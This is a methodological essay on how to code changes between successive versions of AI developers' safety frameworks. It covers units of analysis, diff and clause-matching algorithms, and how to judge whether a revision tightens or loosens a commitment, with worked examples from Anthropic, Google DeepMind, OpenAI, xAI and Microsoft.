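The Naver row is the most debatable, because Zhu coded that sentence together with a second one that comes closer to meeting the rule, beginning "Our goal is to have AI systems evaluated quarterly". In the other three cases he seems to have followed the intent of the rule rather than its wording. That was sensible, since a literal reading would have missed real changes, but a second person working from the written rule could produce a different list of commitments. Nobody tested this, because the models that repeated his coding received the finished list.

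Two additions would fix most of the problem. First, coders would count a sentence with no stated actor as a commitment if it makes sense only with the developer as the actor ("the developer will update the safety case"). Second, they would include a definition or exemption when it determines whether a commitment applies. They would then include DeepMind's threshold because crossing it has consequences under the framework, and OpenAI's footnote because it removes some models from the safeguards. They would still exclude general remarks about risk and Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which version 3.0 separates from the company's own commitments.

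A gap remains in how sentences are grouped into units. One of Zhu's rows for Anthropic's version 2.2 consists of nine words about deleting weights. Another contains four sentences in which Anthropic promises not to train certain models without the required security, to monitor capabilities during training, to pause if necessary, and to prepare internal stakeholders for a pause. He coded the whole passage once, as a loosening. A coder who divided the text more finely could have made three or four units of it, and would then have had to determine what happened to each promise. For one xAI revision, Zhu added a special ruling that a sentence containing "may also provide" was a separate commitment, which suggests that he found the boundaries unclear.

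The grammar's "aim" component can be used to separate commitments. A new action starts a new commitment, while sentences that only add conditions, reasons or detail belong to the existing one. Monitoring, pausing and preparing stakeholders are different actions, so they would be three commitments. The promise not to train without the security and the promise to pause are two ways of stating one requirement. The promise to run four tests would also be one commitment, because it has one action with four objects. The coder can list the objects beneath it and mark which ones the developer dropped or added.

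### How larger units changed a published figure

Unit size clearly affected Zhu's main result, the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's own account. He counted a change as unidentified if the account gave only its general subject. Across the eight version pairs that had an account, 252 of 392 changes (64%) were unidentified. When he grouped the changes by framework section, the share fell to 49% of 170 units.

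The texts and accounts had not changed. The fall comes from how he combined the labels. He counted a section as announced if the account identified any one of the changes in it. Suppose the developer in the opening example announces its new manipulation test but does not mention the two it has dropped. Two of the three changes are unannounced when coded by item, but the section containing them still counts as announced.

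Zhu also tried a majority rule, under which a section counts as unidentified if more than half of its changes do, and got 58%. Moving from commitments to sections under the majority rule lowered the figure by six points, and changing the rule for combining labels lowered it by another nine. Reports of section-level figures should therefore state the combining rule.

On a more lenient count, which leaves out changes whose general subject the account mentioned, the share fell from 30% to 20%. The conclusion that these accounts leave out a good deal holds for both units, but the phrase "two-thirds of changes" is accurate only for commitments. The 49% is instead the share of changed sections in which the account failed to identify even one change properly.

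Small units also affect how much each developer contributes to a pooled figure. Two Anthropic revisions and one Meta revision account for 246 of the 392 changes, while Microsoft's revision accounts for 21. Some of that difference reflects how much the companies revised, but some must reflect how many separate promises they had written down and how finely the coder divided them. Figures for each version pair are therefore safer than pooled ones.

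### Matching the unit to the question

Sentences are the best unit for a first pass. Software can find them and match the identical ones within seconds, which leaves the coder fewer passages to read. Sentences are a poor final unit because a new paragraph style can change how many there are.

Items suit narrow questions about a list, such as which tests a developer has stopped running. Sections suit a reader who wants to know how much of a long document a revision touched, but they are too large for labelling the direction of change. A section of ten commitments will often contain both a tightening and a loosening, so most sections would be labelled mixed.

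Fixed topics are the right choice for comparing developers, because every framework is scored on the same criteria. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any of the twelve developers achieved on each criterion and calculated that a framework combining the best existing practice would score 54%. On risk governance, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. This calculation isn't possible with commitments, because Anthropic's 69 and Google DeepMind's 33 do not correspond to each other. But when Stelling and colleagues wanted to show that developers had weakened their promises, they too compared individual provisions in successive versions.

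The commitment is the best main unit for a codebook that labels changes between two versions. Each commitment has a requirement that can become tighter or looser, and is small enough that the requirement usually moves in one direction. The coder should also record the section each commitment comes from and, where a list defines what the developer must do, each item in the list. This adds two columns to the coding sheet and lets anyone recount the results by item or by section. Coders who label only whole sections would have to reread both frameworks to recover the commitments.

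## Matching clauses across reorganised versions

Each commitment's counterpart in the later version is easy to find when the developer has edited lightly. In Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, Zhu found 56 commitments unchanged, four loosened and one new. Matching is much harder after a rewrite. Only nine of the 69 commitments he traced from version 2.2 kept the same requirements in version 3.0, and Anthropic had also reorganised the document.

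Software can suggest matches, but each method misses some kinds of reorganisation.

### Why a line diff shows a move as a deletion and an insertion

The standard way to compare two files is to find their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that appears in both files in the same order, whether or not the lines are adjacent. A comparison program then reports every other line as deleted or inserted. *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) gave a fast method for finding this subsequence. According to *Fine-grained Change Detection in Structured Text* (2017), GNU diffutils, a common package for comparing files line by line, uses that method.

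Finding the longest common subsequence also gives the shortest list of edits that turns one file into the other. If the old file has N lines, the new file has M and the common series has L, the number of edits is

D = N + M − 2L

Suppose a framework has five lines, on evaluations, pausing, security, audits and governance, in that order. The developer moves the line on pausing to the end and changes nothing else. The other four lines stay in the same order, so L is 4 and D is 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. One edit deletes the pausing line from second place, and the other inserts it in fifth place.

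The program cannot also match the pausing line, because matches must keep their order in both files. Pausing comes before security in the old file and after it in the new one. Matching pausing would require dropping the matches for security, audits and governance, which would lower L to 2 and raise D to 6.

Rewording causes a second problem. The program matches only identical lines, so if one word changes, it marks the whole line as deleted and a new one as inserted. In text extracted from a PDF, lines usually end where the page margin fell, so one added word can shift every later line break in the paragraph. Coders should therefore put each sentence on its own line before running the comparison.

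Some diff tools also mark moved text. A patch by Beller gave Git, a program for tracking versions of files, an option to colour any line that was removed in one place and added in another. This would catch the pausing line in the example, unless the developer had also reworded it.

### Edit distance with moves

Political scientists who study how parliaments amend bills have the same problem, since drafters often reorder provisions without changing the policy. The usual measure of the difference between two texts, the Levenshtein distance, counts the words an editor would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one into the other. Moving a 100-word paragraph therefore counts as 100 deletions and 100 insertions. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (Hermansson and Cross, 2016) presents an algorithm called DocuToads that counts such a move as a single operation.

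1. The program builds a grid with the words of one text along the top and those of the other down the side. If the words for a cell are the same, the cell gets the value of its upper-left neighbour plus one. All other cells get zero. A passage that appears in both texts therefore forms a diagonal run of rising numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on), and a passage that has moved forms a run away from the main diagonal.
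2. Starting from the end of both texts, the program traces a path back to the beginning and takes the cheapest available step each time. An unchanged word costs nothing, a move or a substitution costs 1, and an insertion or a deletion costs 2. Hermansson and Cross set a minimum length of five words for a move, because otherwise common words such as "the" would produce false ones.
3. The program lists the edits on that path by type and position, so that a researcher can sort them by article.

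The test of DocuToads used twenty European Union acts in which other researchers had identified 525 amendments by hand. Each act had three versions, which gave sixty pairs to compare. DocuToads accounted for 84% of the variation in the hand-coded counts, and the Levenshtein distance accounted for 73%. The two algorithms disagreed substantially on only four pairs, all of which involved large moves. For the 1998 act on the Socrates education programme, the Levenshtein distance between the Council's and the Parliament's versions was 1,768 edits, while DocuToads counted 396. Much of the difference came from reordering that the human coders had ignored, such as the move of a list of actions from Article 2 to Article 3.

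DocuToads would help with a framework that a developer had rearranged but not rewritten. Hermansson and Cross advise using it only when drafters have "redrafted rather than rewritten" a text, because it looks for sequences of identical words. It can also pair the wrong passages. When they examined the 100 articles on which DocuToads and the human coders disagreed most, they found four in which the algorithm had recorded a substitution although the old and new passages were about different topics. In a safety framework, that error would make a removal and an addition look like one edited clause.

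The number of edits is also a poor guide to the direction or importance of a change. In 31 of the 100 articles, the human coders counted a small wording change as an amendment, so the coder still has to read each matched pair.

### Similarity scores and one-to-one assignment

To match clauses that have been rewritten, a program can score the similarity of each old clause to each new one, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, using shared words or a language model's numerical representation of meaning. The position of a clause doesn't affect its score. The coder then has to choose a method for turning the scores into matches, and that choice can change which clauses are matched.

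Suppose the old version contains these two clauses:

- A: "We will publish the results of our capability tests and run those tests every six months."
- B: "We will publish the results of external audits."

The new version contains these:

- 1: "We will publish the results of our capability tests and of external audits."
- 2: "We will run capability tests every six months."

The developer has rearranged its promises but still has to do exactly the same things. Suppose the program produces the following scores, which are invented for the example.

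| | New clause 1 | New clause 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old clause A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Old clause B | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Greedy matching takes the highest score first. It pairs A with 1, which leaves B with 2, for a total of 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00. Optimal assignment chooses the set of pairs with the highest total, so it pairs A with 2 and B with 1, for 0.70 + 0.75 = 1.45. Two clauses allow only two possible assignments, but 69 allow far too many to list. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without checking them all.

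Optimal assignment avoids the very poor match between B and 2. If the coder rejects pairs that score below 0.60, greedy matching leaves B and 2 unmatched, so the coder records the removal of B and the addition of 2, neither of which happened.

The optimal pairs are still misleading here. A coder who compares A only with 2 will think that the developer has stopped publishing test results. Comparing B only with 1 will make the promise to publish audits seem broader. The coder will therefore record one loosening and one tightening, even though the revision changed no requirement.

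### Links for splits and merges

No one-to-one method can represent the example, because the developer divided A between two new clauses and merged B into one of them. DocuToads has a similar restriction, since it matches each word with at most one word in the other text.

With many-to-many links, the coder keeps every pair that scores above the cut-off instead of choosing one partner for each clause. With a cut-off of 0.60, the links are A–1, A–2 and B–1. These links put all four clauses in one group, so the coder reads them together and then labels both A and B neutral.

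| Method | Pairs kept at 0.60 | What the coder would record |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A–1 | A mixed, B removed, 2 added |
| Optimal assignment | A–2, B–1 | A loosened, B tightened |
| Many-to-many links | A–1, A–2, B–1 | A and B neutral |

Splitting A into its two actions first, as the rule for separating commitments requires, would make matching easier. Coders would still need multiple links, because the developer may divide its promises differently in the next version.

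Frameworks repeat phrases such as "we will publish", so a low cut-off can link unrelated clauses, but a high one misses counterparts that use different vocabulary. A fairly low cut-off is better for documents of this length, because a coder can reject a bad suggestion in seconds but may never notice a counterpart that the program didn't suggest.

### Zhu's tracing rule

Zhu defines the counterpart of an earlier commitment as the passage in the later version that governs "the same category and the same object". The category is one of nine kinds of commitment. Six concern evidence about risk: the scope of evaluations, their triggers and thresholds, their methods, the involvement of third parties, disclosure, and the consequences of a result. The other three are governance, security and mitigation. The object is the particular thing the commitment is about, such as the security programme or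 a report. A passage still counts as the counterpart if its number, heading or wording has changed.

Zhu uses a separate label, "relocated", for commitments that move from the framework's binding text to a companion document or to a section of non-binding recommendations. He counts both kinds of move as loosenings in his totals.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table with one column for the company's own plans and another for recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally", so a promise that moved from the binding text to that column no longer binds the company. A footnote describes the column of company plans as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, so the coder should match an old promise with the section that contains the commitment itself.

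A companion document may bind the developer as firmly as the main policy does. Anthropic calls its main policy voluntary and says its separate compliance frameworks address laws such as California's SB 53. A promise that moves to one of those frameworks could become easier to enforce. Recording the destination and comparing the two texts would be better than treating every relocation as a loosening. This choice hardly affects Zhu's totals, since only eight of his 306 material changes to existing commitments are relocations.

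### Three clauses whose label depended on the match

Zhu first labelled the following three commitments as removed. He changed these labels after re-reading the rows where the language models' labels from repeat runs differed from his.

| Earlier commitment | Passage that governs the same matter | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trigger for a comprehensive assessment, including a fourfold increase in effective compute | A schedule for Risk Reports | Weakened |
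| Anthropic's plans for security audits | A paragraph on security testing in its Frontier Compliance Framework | Relocated |
| OpenAI's promise to enable external research and government access | A discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | Weakened |

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable on automated tests, which it defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. A search of version 3.0 for "4x Effective Compute" finds the phrase only in the changelog entry for October 2024. A coder who relied on that search would record the commitment as retained, although Anthropic had dropped it.

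Two of the three repeat runs instead matched the trigger with the promise in version 3.0 to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and Zhu accepted that match. That promise covers the part of the trigger about elapsed time. The part about capability seems to correspond to a second passage. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the model affects the report's analysis. The maximum interval is still about six months, but Anthropic's judgement has replaced the fourfold figure, and the duty to publish a discussion starts at public deployment. "Weakened" seems right, mainly because of the second passage, which is missing from Zhu's notes.

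Under the tracing rule, the security audits in version 2.2 and the outside review in version 3.0 are not counterparts, because they examine different things. Version 2.2 included plans to audit the design and implementation of the security programme, with independent testing by expert red-teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses). In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The two passages are easy to match by mistake because both involve third parties.

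All three repeat runs produced a better match from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This wording describes a current practice rather than a plan, but omits details such as the sampling-based audit of controls. A coder who recorded only "relocated" would leave out both differences.

The dates complicate this match. Zhu quotes the compliance framework of 24 July 2026, five months after version 3.0 took effect, and could not obtain the earlier texts. The changelog lists no change to the security section since December 2025. If the changelog is complete, the paragraph was already in the compliance framework when Anthropic dropped the audit plans from its main policy, which supports the label.

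Whether OpenAI's clauses match depends on how broadly the coder defines the object. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to continue enabling "external research and government access" to increase the depth of testing. Zhu had chosen this as a headline example of a removed commitment. All three repeat runs matched it with the 2025 version's clause on third-party evaluation, and he changed the label to "weakened". The match is reasonable if the object is outside testing of models, but a coder who treats government access as a separate object would have to look for its counterpart separately and might not find one.

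Zhu did not treat this commitment as relocated, because OpenAI's companion document appeared thirteen months after the revision. That was the right choice, since a reader in April 2025 had no companion document to consult.

For both weakened commitments, the comparison in Zhu's appendix still lists "NONE" as the later text. The reader has to find the counterpart in the adjudication note and can't compare the wording there. A coding sheet should quote the matched passage in its own column whenever the label depends on it.

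### How a missed match distorts the counts

Because a missed match counts as one removal and one addition, it also changes the share of loosenings.

Suppose a developer reorganises a framework of ten commitments, loosening two, tightening one and leaving seven unchanged. The correct count is three material changes, of which two (67%) are loosenings. If the coder fails to find the counterparts of two unchanged commitments, they will record those two as removals, which count as loosenings. The count is then four loosenings and one tightening, so loosenings make up 80% of the changes to existing commitments. The coder will also record the two counterparts as additions, which brings the total to seven material changes.

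When a coder misses the counterpart of an unchanged or tightened commitment, the error always adds a loosening. The counterpart is also wrongly scored as an addition, but this doesn't offset the loosening unless the coder counts additions as tightenings, which Zhu doesn't. Poor matching therefore makes a developer seem to have weakened its framework more than it did, especially after a large reorganisation. The three corrections above don't reduce Zhu's count of loosenings, because he includes "removed", "weakened" and "relocated" in the same total. A correction would reduce the count only if the counterpart were at least as strict as the original.

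An incomplete earlier text can also produce false additions. Zhu notes that he over-counts additions for Naver because its 2024 framework was publicly available in English only as a summary page. Some of the nine commitments he recorded as new may have existed in 2024 without appearing in the summary.

### Rules for renamed, merged and split sections

A coder should not treat a new name as evidence of a new commitment. Google DeepMind's "Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1" became "ML R&D acceleration level 1" in version 3.0 of its framework, but both describe the point at which AI speeds up AI development. The coder should match the two first, then compare them word by word. Version 3.0 dropped the "2x" figure and changed "Can or has been used" to "Has been used", so the threshold now seems to require that someone has actually used the model in this way. Zhu's note on the row covers only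 the dropped figure.

When a developer merges sections, each earlier commitment should keep its own row and link to the merged passage. For example, Anthropic introduced separate Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports in 2024. Its later Risk Reports must cover both subjects, but Anthropic describes them as a new requirement. A coder who accepted that description would record two removals and an addition. Under the merge rule, the coder instead links both older reports to the new one and checks whether each earlier requirement remains. Only the parts of a Risk Report with no predecessor count as additions.

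When a developer splits a section, the earlier commitment should still have only one row, which lists every passage that replaces part of it. The coder labels the combined requirement of these passages, as with the two that replaced the fourfold trigger. A listed passage counts as an addition only if it also contains a requirement that the earlier version lacked.

If a commitment seems to have disappeared, the coder should look in the companion documents that were public on the date of the revision and record the version consulted. A companion document published later can show where the commitment went, but the coder should record it in a separate note with its own date.

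Finally, the coder should compare every removal with every addition, because any pair might be one commitment that the developer rewrote. For Anthropic's version 3.0, Zhu recorded 26 additions, few enough to compare by hand with every commitment marked as removed. A second person should do this check if possible, because the first coder has already decided that those passages do not match.

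## Which changes count, and which way they point

Once the coder has found a commitment's counterpart, what remains is to decide whether the change is material and which way it points.

### Six ways a commitment can change

Zhu calls a change material if it alters at least one of six dimensions of a commitment: its scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, the scope of disclosure, or the consequence. Rewording that keeps the same force, reorganisation, spelling corrections and updated cross-references do not count. His test applies to single commitments, unlike California's "material modification", which is undefined.

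Scope is the range of models, risks or activities that a commitment covers. For example, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes security measures against the theft of model weights. Version 3.1 (2026) has a wider scope because the same measures are also meant to prevent "unauthorized modification".

The other dimensions cover when a duty starts, who has to act, how firmly the developer commits, what it will reveal and to whom, and what it must do when an evaluation gives a certain result. The table's xAI examples come from Stelling and colleagues, and its Microsoft and Anthropic examples come from Zhu.

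| Dimension | Tightening | Loosening | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The duty covers more | The duty covers less, or an exemption grows | Google DeepMind's security measures now cover tampering as well as theft (tightening) |
| Threshold or trigger | The duty starts sooner or recurs more often | It starts later or recurs less often | Microsoft promises a discussion of its framework every twelve months, not every six (loosening) |
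| Actor | An outsider gains a role, or a particular body has to act | An outsider loses a role, or the developer can choose who acts | xAI dropped its commitment to have external red teams test its safeguards (loosening) |
| Strength of obligation | The verb is firmer | The verb is weaker | xAI "may notify" law enforcement, having earlier promised to do so "immediately" (loosening) |
| Scope of disclosure | More information, or more recipients | Less information, or fewer recipients | xAI may show unredacted publications to "vetted and qualified" red teams, where it had earlier written only "qualified" (loosening) |
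| Consequence | A result obliges the developer to do more | It obliges the developer to do less | Anthropic promised in version 1.0 to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safety procedures fell behind, and in version 2.0 to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" (loosening) |

Zhu's definition of a strengthened commitment lists greater obligation, broader scope, a lower threshold, more third-party involvement and more disclosure. It doesn't specify which changes to consequences count as strengthening, or how to score a switch from one internal body to another, so the table extends his logic to both. The direction of two of the listed changes depends on what they apply to. Broader scope strengthens a commitment when it applies to a duty, but weakens it when it applies to an exemption. A lower threshold strengthens a commitment when crossing it triggers safeguards, but weakens it when the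 threshold is the pass mark for the safeguards themselves.

A more general check is to compare the conduct each wording allows. Let O be all the ways a developer could act without breaking the old promise, and N all the ways it could act without breaking the new one.

- If everything in N is also in O, but not the reverse, the change is a tightening.
- If everything in O is also in N, but not the reverse, it is a loosening.
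- If N and O are the same, it is neutral.
- If each contains conduct that the other excludes, it is mixed.

Microsoft loosened its promise, even though it added the firm-sounding words "at least" before "every twelve months". A company that discusses its framework every six months keeps both the old and new promises, but one that does so once a year keeps only the new one. This comparison works less well on clauses so vague that nobody can say what would break them.

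### The ladder of obligation

For the strength of an obligation, Zhu uses a scale with four rungs:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", and statements of practice in the present tense
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

A wording change is material if it moves a commitment from one rung to another. Replacing "will" with "aim to" is therefore a material loosening, while replacing "must" with "will" is not material because both words are on the top rung.

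The ladder omits several common words, including "shall" and "plan", which are in Zhu's rule for recognising commitments. Developers also use "would", "should", "seek to" and "strive to", which are in neither the ladder nor the rule. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had used "would" for its commitments in February 2025 and "may" throughout the August version. That is a loosening on any sensible ranking, but a coder comparing "would" with "aim to" would have no basis for ranking them.

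The word "may" is harder to code because it can express either a weak promise or a permission. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed stated that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Deleting that statement would remove an exception and leave Anthropic with less freedom, but a coder following the ladder mechanically would treat it as a weak commitment and record its deletion as a loosening. A codebook should therefore treat permissions to do less as part of the duty they limit.

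Some promises are too weak to constrain a company. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind writes that "we may engage relevant and appropriate external actors, including governments". The company keeps that promise whatever it does, so deleting the sentence would not change what it is allowed to do. Zhu would count the deletion as a loosening, which is defensible because the sentence gives outsiders a reason to ask whether the company has consulted anyone. Coders should still mark such rows so that readers can redo the count without them.

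### Comparison with obligation, precision and delegation

Researchers who study treaties also need to describe how firmly a text binds. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given third parties to interpret the rule, apply it or settle disputes about it. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. For example, the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority.

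Abbott and colleagues judge obligation by more than the verb. They rank commitments with conditions or escape clauses below unconditional ones. The UN's climate convention, for example, requires states to take action on greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own development priorities. A developer can weaken a commitment in the same way by writing "will, if deemed necessary". A coder using Zhu's scheme would still record this condition, but as a change of trigger, because the ladder ranks only the verb.

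Legal obligations can also change while a framework's text stays the same, as they did for large developers when SB 53 took effect. A codebook for comparing texts will not record that change.

Delegation overlaps only partly with the actor dimension. Zhu counts any increase in third-party involvement as a tightening, whereas delegation requires the third party to have authority. Adding an external red team that tests safeguards and reports to the developer would therefore count as a tightening under Zhu but not as delegation, because the red team can't decide anything.

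None of the six dimensions corresponds to precision. Yet two of the model cases Zhu used to calibrate the coding are losses of precision, and he labels both as loosenings. In one, Google DeepMind dropped a figure from a threshold, and in the other, it replaced a list of monitoring sources with a general phrase. Coders need an explicit rule for such cases because a vaguer promise is not always a looser one. Abbott and colleagues describe drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed. An instruction to drive slowly would hold them to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would not slow them down.

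Vague rules probably constrain behaviour less than precise ones in most cases where no third party has authority to interpret them, because the parties can choose the readings that suit them. AI developers are in that position with their own frameworks, so it makes sense to treat a loss of precision as a loosening by default, except when the developer hands the judgement to someone else. If a developer replaced a numerical limit with "a level that an independent auditor accepts", the clause would be less precise but the developer would have less freedom. *The Concept of International Delegation* makes the related point that precision in treaties is a sign of high legalization but may be a sign of low delegation.

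Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave out how demanding a rule is, since a non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty. Leaving this out of a codebook would be a serious omission, because most changes developers make to a scope, a threshold or a consequence affect how demanding the promise is. Their three dimensions can therefore supplement Zhu's six but not replace them.

### Lists after "including" and "for example"

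Developers often spell out a commitment with a list, and the coder has to decide whether dropping an item is material. Under Zhu's rule, items define the commitment's scope if they follow "including" or if the list is itself the main content of the commitment, so dropping one is material. Items that follow "for example", "e.g." or "such as" only illustrate the commitment, so dropping one is not material unless the underlying rule changes too. Zhu cites a principle of legal interpretation under which a list after "include" may be incomplete, but he argues that such a list still guarantees every item it names.

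This rule works for most duties. A developer that promises "tests, including external red-teaming" has promised external red-teaming, but it could choose another kind of test if the text said "for example" instead of "including". The rule also works for Google DeepMind's monitoring after release. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 2.0 listed four sources that monitoring should draw on, among them misuse incidents and updated threat modelling, and version 3.0 replaced them with "post-market monitoring". Because the list was part of the commitment, removing it counts as a loosening.

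The "2x" figure that Google DeepMind dropped is a harder test. Version 2.0 set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Read literally, "2x" is an illustration under the coding rule, so dropping it should not be material, but Zhu coded the change as a loosening. He can defend that label because his exemption covers only examples "that do not alter the rule", and "2x" was the only guide to what "substantially" meant. But the coder then has to judge whether the example alters the rule, which the introductory words were supposed to settle.

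The rule also works poorly for lists of permitted reasons. Version 3.0 lets Google DeepMind consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models, and Zhu labels this provision a loosening. The framework lists this factor after the words "considerations such as" and gives the example of similarly capable models that have few safeguards. Under the list rule, adding an illustration there would not be material. Zhu's label is more convincing than the rule, because the company can now cite its own framework when it relies on that factor.

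Sometimes a developer changes only the words that introduce a set of conditions. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind would accept the risk from a model that had reached a misuse threshold "if, for example" the model met conditions on safeguards and security. In version 3.1, the company removed "for example". This tightens the framework, because the company can less easily accept a model on grounds it has not named. The coder should still compare the conditions themselves, because the company also added "mitigations already in place" as a possible reason for judging security adequate.

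Meta made the opposite edit when it replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework, changing "i.e." to "e.g." in the definition of a "net new" outcome. This turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu coded the change as not material. But if outcomes can now be "net new" in ways Meta has not listed, the framework covers more of them, and the edit is arguably a small tightening.

The introductory words are still a useful default, but a codebook should tell coders to override them and compare the allowed conduct directly when an example is the only measure of a vague term, when the list names permitted reasons, or when the introductory words themselves have changed.

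### Coding five cases

| Case | Earlier wording | Later wording | Dimension | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Threshold | Loosening |
| Google DeepMind's safety cases | "will be updated through red-teaming" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Strength of obligation, trigger | Loosening |
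| Google DeepMind's governance | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | Actor | Loosening |
| Microsoft's discussion of improvements | "Every six months" | "At least every twelve months" | Trigger | Loosening |
| Renumbered capability levels | Old number | New number, same requirements | None | Neutral |

The research threshold is the least clear of these. Without the "2x", Google DeepMind could count a 50% acceleration as substantial, which would trigger the safeguards earlier, or it could wait until the rate of progress tripled. The change of baseline is better evidence of a loosening, because "historical rates" can include later, faster years than the fixed 2020–2024 period. Suppose that AI progress ran at 1 unit a year in 2020–2024 and 1.5 units in 2025. Doubling the old baseline gives a threshold of 2 units a year, while doubling the 2025 rate gives 3. The switch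 from "Can or has been used" to "Has been used" also narrows the threshold. These two edits would justify the label even if the "2x" had stayed.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict governance. The coder should record this description but base the label on the texts of the two versions, because a more focused definition can still take effect later than the one it replaced.

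A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind loosened its promise to update safety cases by replacing "will", on the first rung, with a verb on the third, and by making updates depend on whether monitoring shows a need for them. The second edit alone would have loosened the promise.

The governance change is smaller than it first appears. Version 2.0 named two of Google DeepMind's own councils "and/or" a third at Google, so involving any one of them seems to have been enough. The change is still a loosening, because the company can now use a different body without departing from its framework. That label applies only to the public commitment. The same councils may still do the work, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a change in a public commitment need not reflect a change in internal practice.

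Renumbering levels is neutral if the developer updates the clauses that refer to the old numbers. If level 2 becomes level 3, but a security requirement still starts at "level 2", the requirement now applies to different models.

### The alternatives that Zhu rejected

Zhu considered three other ways to define a material change before he started coding. The broadest was to count every textual edit. He rejected it because editorial corrections would inflate the total, as the six editorial passages in Anthropic's redline of version 3.1 would have done. However, one of those six was a "permissive sentence", which is odd to exclude under a codebook that ranks "may" as a commitment. Coders should list the edits they exclude so that others can find cases like this one.

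The second alternative was to score both versions against an external quality rubric, which would miss changes outside its criteria. The results of Stelling and colleagues also suggest that criteria and changes do not correspond one to one. They lowered Google DeepMind's score on a single monitoring criterion for two changes, the loss of the list of sources and the weaker promise about safety cases. xAI's new discretionary wording lowered its scores on four criteria. Counting the scores that fell would therefore give a poor count of the changes, although a rubric can help show which changes matter.

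Zhu's last alternative was to code only modal verbs such as "will" and "may", which software can find almost without error. But of the four loosenings above, only the safety-case clause has a weaker verb. Microsoft "will" hold its discussion in both versions, and the research threshold is a definition with no modal verb. Zhu writes that scope, actor and consequence account for most of the material changes in his corpus. His paper breaks the results down by type of commitment, not by dimension, so checking that claim requires the coding sheet he released.

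His reasons for rejecting all three are sound. His own definition lacks a rule for precision, which a codebook could fix by adding a seventh dimension or a note under each of the existing ones. His dimensions also overlap, since "if deemed necessary" could count under trigger or under strength of obligation. The overlap doesn't affect how the direction of a change is judged, but it would affect counts of changes by dimension.

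### Three situations that "neutral" can blur

The code "neutral" applies to text that the developer has left unchanged or reworded, but not to changes that seem to cancel out.

Google DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 contains all three. The promise to "review the Framework periodically" is identical in both. In a note on risk assessment, the company changed "commensurate with" to "proportionate with", which makes the text neither stronger nor weaker.

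The third situation arises in the rules for models that reach a threshold for AI research. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind required risk-reducing measures before external deployment and "large scale internal deployment". In version 3.1, it replaced the second phrase with "high-risk internal deployment". The rules now cover small but dangerous internal deployments and no longer cover large ones that the company considers low-risk. The change is therefore mixed, and labelling it neutral would hide both the added requirement and the dropped one.

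Zhu uses one code, "retained", for commitments whose text is identical and for those reworded without material change. Separate codes would be more useful because software can confirm that text is identical, so nobody needs to check it again, whereas a second coder might dispute the judgement that a rewording made no material change.

A clause can also change in effect even if its wording stays the same. When Google DeepMind rewrote its research threshold, every safeguard tied to that threshold began to apply at a different point. The coder should label the change once, at the definition, and mark the dependent clauses neutral, with a note that refers to the definition. Otherwise one edit to a definition could be counted as a dozen loosenings.

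### Comparing with the previous version or the first

All the labels so far compare a version with the one directly before it. A coder could instead compare each version with the first one that contained the commitment. The two methods give different results when a developer loosens a clause and later restores it, as Google DeepMind partly did with its clause on monitoring after release.

| Version | What the framework contains on monitoring | Compared with the previous version | Compared with version 2.0 |
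|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Four named sources, including misuse incidents | – | – |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | "post-market monitoring as appropriate" | Loosening | Loosening |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same phrase, plus "we strive to learn" from monitoring, including from the handling of incidents | Tightening | Loosening |

Version 3.1 is tighter than version 3.0 because it restores a reference to incidents. It is still looser than version 2.0 because "strive" is a weaker verb and the passage still omits the other three sources. Readers need both the April 2026 label and the comparison with version 2.0 to see that the company weakened its promise and then partly restored it.

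If Microsoft went back to a discussion every six months, that revision would be a tightening compared with the 2026 framework but neutral compared with the original. Over the two revisions, a coder who compares each version with the previous one would record one loosening and one tightening, while a coder who compares each version with the original would end with no change.

The named councils need the same double comparison. Google DeepMind added a governance section in version 3.1, but that doesn't prove the company has restored the old commitment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the section "thin", and a footnote elsewhere in the document still refers to "the appropriate governance function".

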